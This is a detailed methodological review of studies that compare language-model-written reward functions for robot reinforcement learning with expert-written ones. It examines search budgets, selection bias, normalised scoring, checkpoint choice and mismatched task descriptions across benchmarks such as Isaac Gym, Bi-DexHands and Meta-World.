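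One participant's reward shows the most common mistake. It gave −1 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. The ranking is plausible, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and keep drinking, because the agent then collects 0.3 at nearly every step without looking for food. The participant had rated each condition separately and forgotten that rewards add up over time. Language models make much the same mistake, which Wang and colleagues found in first drafts and called reward flooding.

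The participants were mostly students who had an hour, while the designers of a major benchmark presumably had more experience and far more time. So the study is better evidence of how people design rewards than of how good the reference rewards are.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) recruited more senior people for a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to set the eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Participants couldn't train policies while they adjusted the weights, but they could see pairs of recorded landings, which landing in each pair a domain expert preferred, and how much reward each would earn under the current weights. Six of them also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's preferences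 overall. Policies trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

The standard error on the 20% is also 20 percentage points. With five people and success rates limited to between 0 and 100%, that is possible only if one person wrote a reward that worked almost every time and the other four wrote rewards that hardly ever worked. So qualified people given the same task and information can produce very different rewards, and a comparison with one expert's code depends a lot on which expert wrote it. The 63% suggests that better feedback helps people considerably, though with 11 participants the size of the effect is very uncertain. Participants also put in a lot of work, adjusting the weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it.

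Published rewards have problems too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight sanity checks to the rewards in 19 publications, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. One check compares how the reward ranks drives with how people rank them. Another calculates how much crash risk an agent maximizing the reward would accept to finish the trip. On the first three checks, most of the rewards failed the tests Knox and colleagues used, and on some tests all of them failed.

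At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, the subject of the first check. One reward penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Driving has no agreed benchmark score, so these failures are about whether a reward captures what people want from a drive. A reward that fails the checks could still train policies that do well on some narrower measure, but the review gives little reason to assume that a reward is sound just because experts wrote it and reviewers accepted it.

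### Rewards fitted to a learner

In computational experiments on overfitting a reward to a learning algorithm, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards in the same grid world. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. When they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so a reward's rank at one discount gave almost no information about its rank at the other.

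They then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants in the one-hour study had written, all of them valid in the easier layouts. The rank correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, a reward scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs the gap shrank, as extreme results tend to when repeated, but it remained large, at roughly 139,000 against 15,000.

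People overfit their rewards in practice as well. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting, since one algorithm is enough to count. Still, one participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with one of the algorithms, while the submitted reward scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

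The learner's settings are part of the expert's solution, so they affect comparisons between expert and model rewards. Text2Reward and Eureka both used settings tuned to the human rewards, which probably hurt the model's rewards more in Text2Reward. GPT-4's single drafts there were trained under those settings without being selected for them, which makes the result of 13 tasks out of 17 somewhat more impressive. Eureka chose its rewards by training candidates under the same settings that Ma and colleagues later used for the final comparison, which may have removed much of the disadvantage.

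In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the bias may instead favor the model-written rewards. They trained everything with SimbaV2, a learner released after HumanoidBench, so the benchmark's designers could not have tried their rewards with it. RDA and Eureka, however, chose their rewards by training with it. This mismatch may explain some of the gap between the human and model rewards, and measuring how much would require tuning the learner for the human rewards.

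### Do people choose good variables but combine them badly?

Eureka did better when Ma and colleagues started its search from a reward written by a human. They took this as a sign that people choose good variables but combine them less well. They argue that choosing variables is mostly common sense, while combining them takes specialized experience in reinforcement learning.

The experiment supports the first half of this fairly well. If the human rewards had contained nothing useful that GPT-4 lacked, starting from them should not have helped on every task tried. The second half is more doubtful, because active researchers in the field wrote the reference rewards and should have had that experience. A simpler explanation is that a search guided by the benchmark score will usually improve a reward that nobody had tuned as hard for that score, whether or not people are bad at combining variables.

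Meta-World's V2 rewards also show that human designers can put a lot of thought into the formula. Each condition, such as the gripper being in position, gets a value between 0 and 1. When two conditions with values *a* and *b* must both hold, V2 combines them with a formula called the Hamacher product:

$$\frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

Suppose the gripper is nearly in position (0.9) but barely has hold of the object (0.1). The average of these scores is 0.5, which rewards the arm quite well for doing the easy half of the job. Their Hamacher product is about 0.1, so the arm has to improve its grip to earn much more.

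Testing whether people are worse at this step would require giving a person the same starting reward, training records and number of training runs as the model. The closest existing study is the one-hour experiment by Booth and colleagues, which had a stated time limit but used a small grid world and no language model. Muslimani and colleagues counted how many times their participants adjusted the weights, but also had no model for comparison. No published study appears to have given experts a stated limit on time or training runs and then compared their rewards with a model's.

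## How many attempts and how much feedback does each side get?

Nobody knows how many versions of a reference reward its designers tried, but papers do give the count for the language model's side. Each Eureka score that Ma and colleagues reported is the best of five searches with up to 80 trainings each, which makes up to 400 trainings per task and up to 11,600 for all 29 tasks. They used each human reward as it stood, without any search, and measured its score with five training runs.

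The number of attempts can decide which side wins. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which a language model works under three sets of instructions, one for proposing unusual rewards, one for making cautious repairs to the best reward so far, and one for combining two good rewards. The paper varies the size of this search on Ant, an Isaac Gym task in which a four-legged robot has to run as fast as possible. The fixed human reward scored 6.33, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

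| Rounds × candidates per round | Total candidates | Score on Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 ± 0.31 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 ± 0.61 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 ± 1.11 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 ± 0.19 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 ± 0.46 |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.68 ± 0.68 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 ± 0.26 |

On Ant, the expert's reward beats the model's when the search stops at 16 candidates and loses when it runs to 80 or more. With 20 or 40 candidates, the two are too close to call. A paper's conclusion about Ant would therefore have depended on whether it ran one round of search or five. But on AllegroHand, where a robot hand turns an object to target orientations, the best of the model's 16 first drafts already scored 16.6 against 11.4 for the human reward, and a larger search widened the lead.

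### Lucky runs and better rewards

Picking the best of many candidates raises the score partly because some rewards are better than others and partly because some had a lucky training run.

When scores are noisy, picking the highest-scoring reward overstates how good it is, and this selection bias grows with the number of attempts. Suppose 16 candidate rewards are equally good, and their scores from single training runs are normally distributed around the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 0.18 better than a typical candidate even though it is no better. With 80 candidates, the highest score will on average be 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, and the winner will look about 0.24 better.

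A standard deviation of 0.10 is realistic for these tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, ran Eureka on ten Bi-DexHands tasks and trained five policies on each final reward. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0.004 on the easiest task to 0.465, with a median of about 0.08.

Retraining on new seeds removes the bias, because the luck of the first run doesn't carry over to the next. Ma and colleagues did this by training five new policies on each final reward.

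A smaller bias returns if researchers retrain the winners of several searches and report the highest average, which is the most natural reading of "maximum over restarts". An average of five runs has a standard deviation of 0.10/√5, or about 0.045. The best of five such averages lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which adds about 0.05. If Ma and colleagues instead picked the best search by its original single-run score and retrained only that reward, no bias remains. In this example, luck therefore adds at most about 0.05 on average, which would matter for a near-tie but could not explain a large win.

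When the candidates truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise between runs, τ the standard deviation of the rewards' true quality, and *c* the factor for the number of candidates (1.77 for 16, 2.43 for 80). If both follow bell curves, the winner's average lead over a typical candidate splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{c\,\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}_{\text{apparent lead}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{c\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

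With 80 candidates, σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.20, the winner appears to lead by 0.54. After retraining, the lead would be about 0.43, because the other 0.11 was luck. This calculation is simplified, since real success rates can't go below 0 or above 1 and later candidates build on earlier ones. But true differences between candidates are often large. In the button-press round described earlier, eight rewards from the same model produced success rates from 0% to 89%. Most of what a search like Eureka gains is therefore probably real improvement. The comparison is still flawed, because only one side had the chance to improve its reward by searching.

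Selection bias causes mistakes when evaluations are noisy and nobody repeats them. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied automated searches for "scaffolds", programs that organize a series of language-model calls to solve a problem. The problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and each search chose its scaffold based on three evaluations. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times on the same problems, the scaffolds scored lower than before. On separate test problems, they all did worse than a majority vote over several answers.

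Liu and colleagues may have seen something similar in reward design. When they removed parts of their method, the reduced method often produced rewards that scored well during the search but worse in the final test. They attributed this to overfitting, and selecting on one noisy run would have the same effect. They also trained policies for 20,000 epochs (rounds of collecting data and updating the policy) in the final test, compared with 3,000 during the search, so some of these rewards may have suited short training better.

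### Access to the benchmark score

Eureka uses the benchmark score to select and revise its candidate rewards, so it can discard any that fail to raise the score, however sensible they look. The people who wrote the reference rewards may have had equally good feedback, since Eureka's two test suites supplied both the scores and the reference rewards.

In some experiments, the search depends on the expert's reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared published methods on four suites: Meta-World, Gym MuJoCo, HumanoidBench and Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks such as feeding a person or scratching an itch. On Meta-World, the supervised methods that rank candidates used the success flag. On the other three suites, they used how much reward the trained policies earned under the human-written reference reward. These methods therefore used the reference reward to choose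 which candidates to keep, although the language model never saw its code.

This is reasonable for comparing search methods, since all the supervised methods get the same signal. A dense human reward also distinguishes a poor policy from a slightly better one, which a success flag can't do. But using one rules out the conclusion that these methods could replace the expert on those suites. On a new task with no reference reward, someone would first have to write one or find another way to measure success.

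That can be hard even when the task is easy to describe. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), whose search also relies on a task score, names this as a key limitation and gives the example of making a four-legged robot walk with a "nice" gait, which has no obvious formula.

Unsupervised searches avoid the problem by using a substitute for the score. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the substitute was a vision-language model that looked at 20 evenly spaced frames of each recorded attempt and rated how fully the policy had completed the task. The study includes two versions of one search that differ only in the ranking signal, and the one using the reference reward did better than the one using the vision-language model. Both did well, so access to the expert's reward helps but isn't essential.

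Feedback can also enter while researchers are developing a method. The unsupervised version had no access to the benchmark score during a search, but its designers used that score to compare 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The last configuration scored 0.21 higher than the method they had started from, and some of that gain could reflect selection. To check for this, they redid the final ranking without those four tasks, and then without any of the seven tasks they had used during development. The order of the top two methods did not change. Few papers on reward search report this trial and error so openly, although it is part of the effort on the model's side.

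### Tuning the expert's own reward

A supervised search with 80 trainings has two advantages over a fixed human reward. It uses the language model's ideas, and it has 80 chances to find a reward that scores well. An experiment can separate these advantages by also allowing 80 trainings to improve the human reward, without a language model's help.

The simplest way is to keep the expert's formula and search only over its numbers. Isaac Gym's reward for balancing a pole on a cart, as Zhang and colleagues reproduce it, is

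$$r = 1 - \theta^2 - 0.01\,|v_{\text{cart}}| - 0.005\,|v_{\text{pole}}|$$

where θ is the angle of the pole, and v_cart and v_pole are the speeds of the cart and the pole. (A further rule penalizes the cart for straying too far.) Someone chose 0.01 and 0.005. A tuning program could try 80 other pairs of numbers, train one policy on each, keep the pair with the best benchmark score and retrain it on five new seeds. If the language model's reward still won, its code would deserve the credit. If the tuned human reward caught up, the advantage would have come from the number of attempts.

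This kind of search is older than the work with language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes AutoRL, a method from 2019, as large-scale tuning of predefined reward components. Ma and colleagues list AutoRL among earlier methods that searched only over the parameters of a supplied reward template, and they are right that such methods are less general than Eureka, which needs no template. AutoRL could still have been used as a baseline, because all 29 of their tasks came with a human-written reward that could have served as the template.

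There are good reasons to think the tuned human reward would be a serious competitor. For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from later rounds of language-model design, and suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjust the weights. An ordinary optimizer can adjust weights without a language model.

Liu and colleagues also found that the weights on reward terms strongly affect performance. Their method, MLREF, keeps a pool of reward terms and sets each term's weight by combining the language model's assessment with how closely the term tracked performance in training. When the language model alone set the weights, performance fell to an average of 64% of the full method's across three tasks. Most of the loss came from stacking blocks, where the success rate dropped from 0.31 to 0.04, and results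 on that task varied widely between seeds.

Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the human reward on some of the two-handed tasks, which is close to this experiment but doesn't replace it. GPT-4 could rewrite the whole function, so the result can't show how much new weights alone would have improved the human reward.

A more direct test would give an expert the same 80 trainings, in five rounds of 16. Participants in the study by Booth and colleagues tried about four rewards each in an hour, so writing 80 would take much longer. But most of the 80 could be small variations generated by a script. The comparisons by Ma, Zhang and Chang and their colleagues always use the fixed reference reward as the human side. They therefore show whether it's worth running a search when a benchmark reward already exists, but not whether a language model designs rewards better than a person with the same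 resources.

### Repeated sampling without revision

Repeated sampling is a simple way to check whether revision helps more than extra first drafts would. Researchers ask the model for many independent first drafts, train a policy on each and keep the best, without revising any. Ma and colleagues found that the best of 32 drafts did worse than two rounds of 16, but they did not report this check for the full budget of 80 drafts.

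*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran Eureka on the ten MT10 tasks from Meta-World with 80 candidates divided in different ways, from a single round of 80 first drafts to 80 successive revisions of one reward. Across the ten tasks, the single round scored 0.01 higher than Eureka's original five rounds of 16, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.02. On the three tasks that still had room for improvement, it scored 0.04 higher, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Revising the rewards therefore brought no measurable benefit over generating more first drafts.

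Uneven schedules also made little difference. One shrank from 40 candidates in the first round to 5 in the last, and another grew from 5 to 40. On average, both scored within 0.02 of a single round of 80, and the shrinking schedule was also within 0.02 of five rounds of 16. The growing schedule's largest lead was 0.03, over five rounds of 16, which was the weakest of the constant arrangements.

When the study looked at only the first 16 candidates, revision helped on three of the ten tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. On these, a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. The other seven tasks showed no difference between arrangements. This is probably because a hard task needs either feedback or many drafts, and 80 drafts are enough for these tasks.

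This result weakens the claim by Ma and colleagues that evolutionary search is "indispensable", but doesn't refute it for the tasks they studied. Meta-World tasks use one arm with a simple gripper, while many of Ma and colleagues' tasks involved two dexterous hands. The newer study also used Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model than the GPT-4 of 2023, so its first drafts were probably much better than GPT-4's. The study scored each arrangement by the best result seen during the search, without retraining, which leaves the selection bias in. But every arrangement had 80 candidates, so the bias probably raised all their scores by a similar amount.

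Gideoni and colleagues tested the same idea outside reward design, on the use of language models to search for programs that solve open-ended problems. They compared an elaborate system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems, such as fitting circles into a square. Each method could spend $20 per problem on language-model calls. One baseline sampled programs independently and kept the best. It matched ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two. The other baseline generated programs in batches and showed the model earlier programs that had run, chosen at random regardless of how good they were. It matched ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on four.

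ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so the count of wins is uncertain. Brute sampling is harder in reward design because checking a reward takes a whole training run and gives a noisy answer, while checking an arrangement of circles takes almost no time and gives an exact one.

Two of their other findings apply more directly to reward search, and the first concerns hints in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, and in one of three runs with a minimal prompt. A fair comparison of reward searches therefore needs equal prompts as well as equal budgets. Prompts in this field range from a bare task description to Text2Reward's advice on how to build a reward in stages.

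The other finding is that results depend on how people set up the problem. On one inequality, all the methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, all the methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. In reward design, people likewise decide which variables the code can use and which score counts as success, but no budget includes that work.

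### Stopping bad candidates early

Eureka gives every candidate a full training run, even if the policy is clearly not improving. Zhang and colleagues consider this wasteful. Their method, ORSO, divides training into slices, each a hundredth of a full run. After every slice, it measures the policy's score and selects which candidate to train next.

ORSO worked best with a decision rule that gives the next slice to the candidate with the lowest value of *d*√*n*, where *n* is the number of slices the candidate has received and *d* is a factor that starts out the same for all. A candidate's *d* doubles if its average score falls clearly below the best candidate's, after allowing for noise and slow starts. Suppose two candidates have each had four slices with *d* = 1, so both have a value of 2. If the weaker one's *d* then doubles, its value rises to 4, and the stronger one trains alone until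 it has had 16 slices. The weaker candidate still gets another chance later, in case it was a slow starter.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on six Isaac Gym tasks, with GPT-4 writing the candidates and budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 full trainings. Averaged over the tasks, ORSO outperformed the human-written rewards with a budget of 10 trainings, while a single Eureka search uses 80. With 15 trainings, ORSO scored 56% higher than "naive selection", which trains each candidate to the end as Eureka does.

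The 56% compares the two at a budget well below the one Ma and colleagues designed Eureka for. At this smaller budget, only 15 candidates can be fully trained. The 56% would probably shrink with a larger budget. Two of the six tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, are also easy. Still, reaching human level with the compute of ten trainings is a much stronger claim for the model than reaching it with 400, because an expert could plausibly have run ten too.

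ORSO saves training by using more feedback. A budget of ten trainings is split into 1,000 slices, and the method checks the task score after each one. This works when a simulator can calculate the score quickly, but it would be far less practical if a person had to watch a video each time.

The rule for dividing the budget matters most when there are many candidates. In a test on Ant, Zhang and colleagues fixed the set at 48 or 96 rewards and the budget at 15 trainings, too few to train every reward to the end. ORSO with the rule above reliably found a good reward. Greedier rules, which commit early to the reward that looks best, did not beat the human reward on average. With the same rewards and budget, the language model could therefore beat the human reward or fail to, depending on how the search divided the budget.

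### How recent papers report their searches

The newer papers differ in what they count as one attempt, and in whether they report a typical search or the best one.

| Source | Trainings per search | Result reported for the model's side | Human side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 80 | Best of five searches, 400 trainings in all | Fixed reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Equivalent of 5, 10 or 15 | Average over repeated runs | Fixed reward |
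| Chang and colleagues | 80 | Best reward found, retrained on five seeds | Fixed reward |
| Liu and colleagues | 27 | Best of three searches, 81 trainings in all | Scores from an earlier paper |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | 40 for most methods | Average over five or ten searches | Main comparison is between search methods |

Liu and colleagues reported the best of three MLREF searches but counted all three against its budget. Each search had nine rounds of three candidates, for a total of 81 trainings, and the rival methods got 80 each. They also chose the winner before the final retraining on five seeds, which removes the selection bias. This is fairer than reporting the best of five searches and stating the budget for only one.

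Its weakness is that each method gets only one overall result per task. The paper's standard deviations measure how much the final policies vary between seeds, but if someone repeated the entire procedure, the language model would write different rewards and the ranking might change. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* addresses this by averaging complete searches, with ten per task on two suites and five per task on the others. This average estimates the result a user can expect from running the method once, while the best of five searches estimates the result of running it five times and keeping the best.

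Liu and colleagues were less careful with the human rewards. They took the scores from an earlier paper on a rival method, RF-Agent, instead of training on those rewards themselves. Scores on these tasks depend heavily on the training set-up. On Ant, Eureka's rewards scored 12.35 in their experiments and 6.59 in those of Chang and colleagues, who measured the human reward at 6.33. The two teams used different language models, which may explain some of the gap, but Liu and colleagues also trained on every final reward for 20,000 epochs. Unless the borrowed human scores came from equally long training, MLREF's lead over the experts is partly due to the difference in training time.

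## How is success scored, and does the score change the winner?

The same reward can earn a better score with a longer training run or a different scoring rule. After training, researchers choose which checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) to score, what to measure, and how to combine tasks whose scores have different units. These choices can widen or narrow the gap between a language model's reward and an expert's, and sometimes change which one scores higher.

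The table compares the choices in five papers. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the human scores that Liu and colleagues borrowed. It describes a search that arranges candidate rewards in a tree and uses a method from game-playing programs to choose which one to revise next.

| Source | Score for each policy | Way of combining tasks | Ratings of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
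| Xie and colleagues | Success rate over the course of training | Count of tasks "similar or better" | Their own verdicts, on six tasks without an expert comparison |
| Ma and colleagues | Success rate, speed, distance or error, at the best of ten checkpoints | Count of tasks; human-normalised score, limited to 0–3 | 20 viewers compared two videos |
| Gao and colleagues | The same measures, at the best checkpoint | Human-normalised score, no limit | None |
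| Lee and colleagues | Success rate | Average success rate | GPT-4.1 rated videos |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | Success rate, distance, speed, time balanced or time on target | Wins between pairs of runs | Two raters, 257 clips |

### Best checkpoint or last?

To score a final reward, Ma and colleagues trained five policies on it and tested each at ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They then averaged the highest score from each policy.

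Scoring a training run by its peak instead of its final value matters a lot when performance is unstable. In the CatchUnderarm task, a pair of robot hands has to pass an object from one palm to the other. The Eureka appendix records one training run on the human reward for this task. The success rate climbed to 0.25 at one snapshot but had dropped to 0.03 by the last. It peaked at 0.33, which the appendix reports as the human reward's success rate, instead of the final 0.03. On some other tasks the choice hardly matters. One of Eureka's rewards for turning an object in a robot hand peaked at 9.29 and ended at 8.83.

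Scoring by the best checkpoint helps both sides, but it helps the side with more erratic training more. Suppose a policy has stopped improving and its ten checkpoint scores vary independently around the same average. The highest will be about 1.54 standard deviations above that average. The rule therefore adds 0.15 to the score if the standard deviation is 0.10, but only 0.05 if it is 0.03, so an erratic reward could finish 0.10 ahead of an equally good but steadier one. Ma and colleagues found that training on Bi-DexHands was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, and suspected that this was because the learner's settings suited the human rewards. The rule therefore probably favours Eureka slightly.

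Keeping the best checkpoint is still reasonable in practice, since a designer who can measure the benchmark score would save the best policy. A designer without that score can't do this, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested a substitute, keeping the checkpoint that earns the most under the candidate reward itself. This was one of only four design choices, out of 30 in that experiment, that clearly helped.

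### The human-normalised score

Scores on Isaac Gym tasks come in different units. The score for Ant is a speed, the score for a hovering drone is its distance from a target with a minus sign, and the score for AllegroHand is a number of successes in a row. Ma and colleagues put them on one scale with this formula:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

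If the human reward beats the sparse one, the sparse reward scores 0, the human reward scores 1, and a method that improves on the sparse reward by twice as much as the human reward does scores 2.

Gao and colleagues use the same formula without the absolute value. The two versions agree when the human reward beats the sparse reward, as it does on all seven of their Isaac Gym tasks, but give opposite signs when the human reward does worse. For example, if the sparse reward scores 0.30, the human reward 0.20 and the method 0.40, the method has beaten both. The original formula gives it +1, but the version without the absolute value gives it −1. The original is therefore safer, although in this case it gives the human reward −1, so a score of 1 no longer means human level.

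A bigger problem arises when the human reward is only slightly better than the sparse one, because the formula then divides by a very small number. On one task scored by success rate, the sparse reward might score 0.10, the human reward 0.12 and the method 0.20, which gives the method a human-normalised score of 0.10/0.02, or 5. On another, the sparse reward might also score 0.10, but the human reward 0.80 and the method 0.60, which gives 0.50/0.70, or 0.71.

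For their headline average, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. With that limit, the 5 becomes a 3 and the average over the two tasks is 1.86, which looks like an 86% improvement on the human reward. But the human reward has the higher mean success rate, at 0.46 compared with 0.40 for the method.

Limiting the scores prevents the worst distortions. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet has a human-normalised score of 11.98, which would raise an average over 29 tasks by 0.31 without the limit. But the limits are lopsided, since a task can score up to two points above human level and only one point below it. A method that scored 3 on half its tasks and 0 on the other half would average 1.5, which would count as a 50% improvement over human level even though the method failed on half the tasks.

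Eureka matched or beat the human reward on most tasks, but the 52% headline gain could come from modest gains on many tasks or large gains on a few. For example, eight tasks at the score's upper limit and 21 exact ties would give an average gain of 55%. Eureka also had higher plain success rates on Bi-DexHands, which are better evidence because they don't depend on the gap between the human and sparse rewards.

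### One set of results, several verdicts

Gao and colleagues reran Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with GPT-4o and a budget of 80 candidates per task. They published the raw scores, which lets readers summarize the same results in different ways. The last column is derived from the other three.

| Task | Sparse | Human | Eureka | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (run fast) | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 0.85 |
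| Anymal (follow target velocities) | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid (run fast) | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 0.84 |
| Quadcopter (hover at a point) | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| AllegroHand (turn an object) | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 1.98 |
| FrankaCabinet (open a cabinet) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| ShadowHand (turn an object) | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 1.44 |

The average human-normalised score is 2.00, which looks like a 100% improvement on the expert. Capping scores at 3 lowers the average to 1.45. The median is 1.04, close to a tie with the expert.

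FrankaCabinet accounts for almost half of the total used to calculate the 2.00, and its score is very uncertain. The human and sparse rewards are only 0.07 apart on this task, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.07 or 0.08 for each. If the human reward had averaged 0.14 instead of 0.11, which could easily happen with five other seeds, Eureka's human-normalised score would have been 4.8 instead of 6.9. Eureka clearly did better on FrankaCabinet, but the data are too noisy to tell whether its score should be nearer five or seven.

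Counting tasks avoids this problem but ignores the size of each win. Eureka beat the human reward on five of the seven tasks, or 71%. Its 0.02 win on Anymal, where both rewards train a nearly perfect policy, counts as much as its win on AllegroHand, where its score is almost double the human reward's. The count also depends on what qualifies as a tie. If "on par" means within 10% of the human score, Humanoid becomes a tie and Eureka "matches or exceeds" the expert on six of the seven tasks, or 86%.

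Limiting scores to 3 also changes how the language-model methods compare with each other. Gao and colleagues report averages of 2.68 for RF-Agent, 2.03 for REvolve (an earlier method that keeps a population of rewards and combines them) and 2.00 for Eureka. With the limit, these averages fall to 1.58, 1.38 and 1.45. RF-Agent still comes first, but its lead over Eureka shrinks from 0.68 to 0.13, and Eureka overtakes REvolve.

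*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares every run of one method with every run of another on the same task, instead of dividing by a human score. It counts the higher benchmark score as a win and a tie as half a win, then converts the wins into ratings like those used in chess. No single task can dominate these ratings, but a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

### Goals the score leaves out

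An expert's reward can lose on the benchmark score because its designer also had goals that the score doesn't measure. For example, Ma and colleagues scored Isaac Gym's Humanoid task only by forward progress, but the benchmark's own reward almost certainly includes posture and economy of movement. The reward code for this task in their appendix takes as inputs weights for staying upright and facing the right way, and penalties for energy use, overextended joints and falling. A policy trained on such a reward gives up some speed for a steadier gait that uses less energy, a tradeoff that a search selecting only for speed does not favor.

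Other suites have the same mismatch. For walking in HumanoidBench, the reference reward multiplies three terms, for upright posture, for a forward speed close to 1 m/s, and for low effort. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the benchmark score for the same task is forward speed alone. A policy that moves at full speed with a posture term of 0.5 loses half of its reward but none of its score. In Gym MuJoCo, the reference rewards for running subtract a cost for effort, while the study's score is the distance covered. (The bias runs the other way if researchers score policies by the reference reward itself, because the expert's policies then train on exactly the measure that decides the comparison.)

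An experiment in which a person guided one of Eureka's searches shows how much the choice of goal can matter. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and the person then watched the trained humanoid and commented in everyday language. The first policy moved in forward squat jumps, the second waddled like a duck with its torso very low, and the third hopped on one foot. In the last comment, the person pointed out that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso. The search used five rewards, compared with 80 in an ordinary search.

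The final policy ran about a quarter slower than the best ordinary Eureka policy, and 15 of the 20 viewers preferred it. If viewers had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Viewers compared only one pair of videos, but the result shows that people can prefer the policy with the worse score. Neither video showed a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward, so the result doesn't show whether viewers would prefer Eureka's running to the expert's.

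### Task descriptions that don't match the score

For some tasks in Bi-DexHands, the description that GPT-4 received doesn't match the rule that decided whether a policy had succeeded. The clearest cases are the four door tasks, as Ma and colleagues print them:

| Task | Description given to the model | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Handle distance below 0.5 |
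| DoorCloseOutward | Open a closed door | Handle distance below 0.5 |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Handle distance above 0.5 |
| DoorOpenOutward | Close an open door | Handle distance below 0.5 |

The handle distance is probably the gap between the handles of a double door, which would be small when the door is closed. If so, the first three descriptions are the opposite of what their rules reward. The fourth description fits its rule, but the rule then contradicts the task's name. If a small distance means an open door instead, the fourth description is wrong. The four descriptions can't all be right, because DoorCloseInward and DoorOpenOutward have the same rule but opposite descriptions. One of the rules may be a misprint. Gao and colleagues, who used only DoorCloseOutward, print the same description and rule for it.

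These errors probably put the language model at a disadvantage. The benchmark's designers presumably knew which way the door should move when they wrote the human reward, while GPT-4 may have been told the opposite. Eureka's search could correct for this. The rebuilt version of Language to Rewards had less chance to, because its template has a blank for whether the doors should be open or closed, and it had only one round of candidates to fill it in.

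Several other rules are looser than their descriptions:

- The kettle task is to pour water into a bucket, but a policy succeeds if the spout comes within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out.
- The bottle task is to open a bottle without letting the cap fall, but the rule only checks that the cap is more than 0.03 away.
- The block-pushing task is to push two blocks to their goals. The rule gives half a point if only the left block arrives and nothing if only the right one does, so a "success rate" of 0.5 could come from a policy that never moves both.

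Every method is scored by the same rules, so the scores can be compared fairly. But success requires less than the task names suggest. When GPT-4's revision of the human kettle reward raised the success rate to 0.91, the policy had become much better at holding a spout near a bucket, which is only part of pouring.

### Ratings by vision-language models

Success rates don't capture how a robot completes a task, so Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well the robot followed the written instruction. It rated five videos of each policy, four times each, on a five-point scale, and they rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

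On the four HumanoidBench tasks, the winner depends on the measure. Eureka had a slightly higher success rate than RDA, but RDA had the higher rating, 0.70 against 0.47. The results differ because a policy can succeed in a way that earns a low rating. On the package task, Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the goal instead of pushing it there. RDA's policies reached full success early in the search, but their rating was only 0.30 because the robot was leaning on the box with its torso. Later rounds raised the rating to 0.68.

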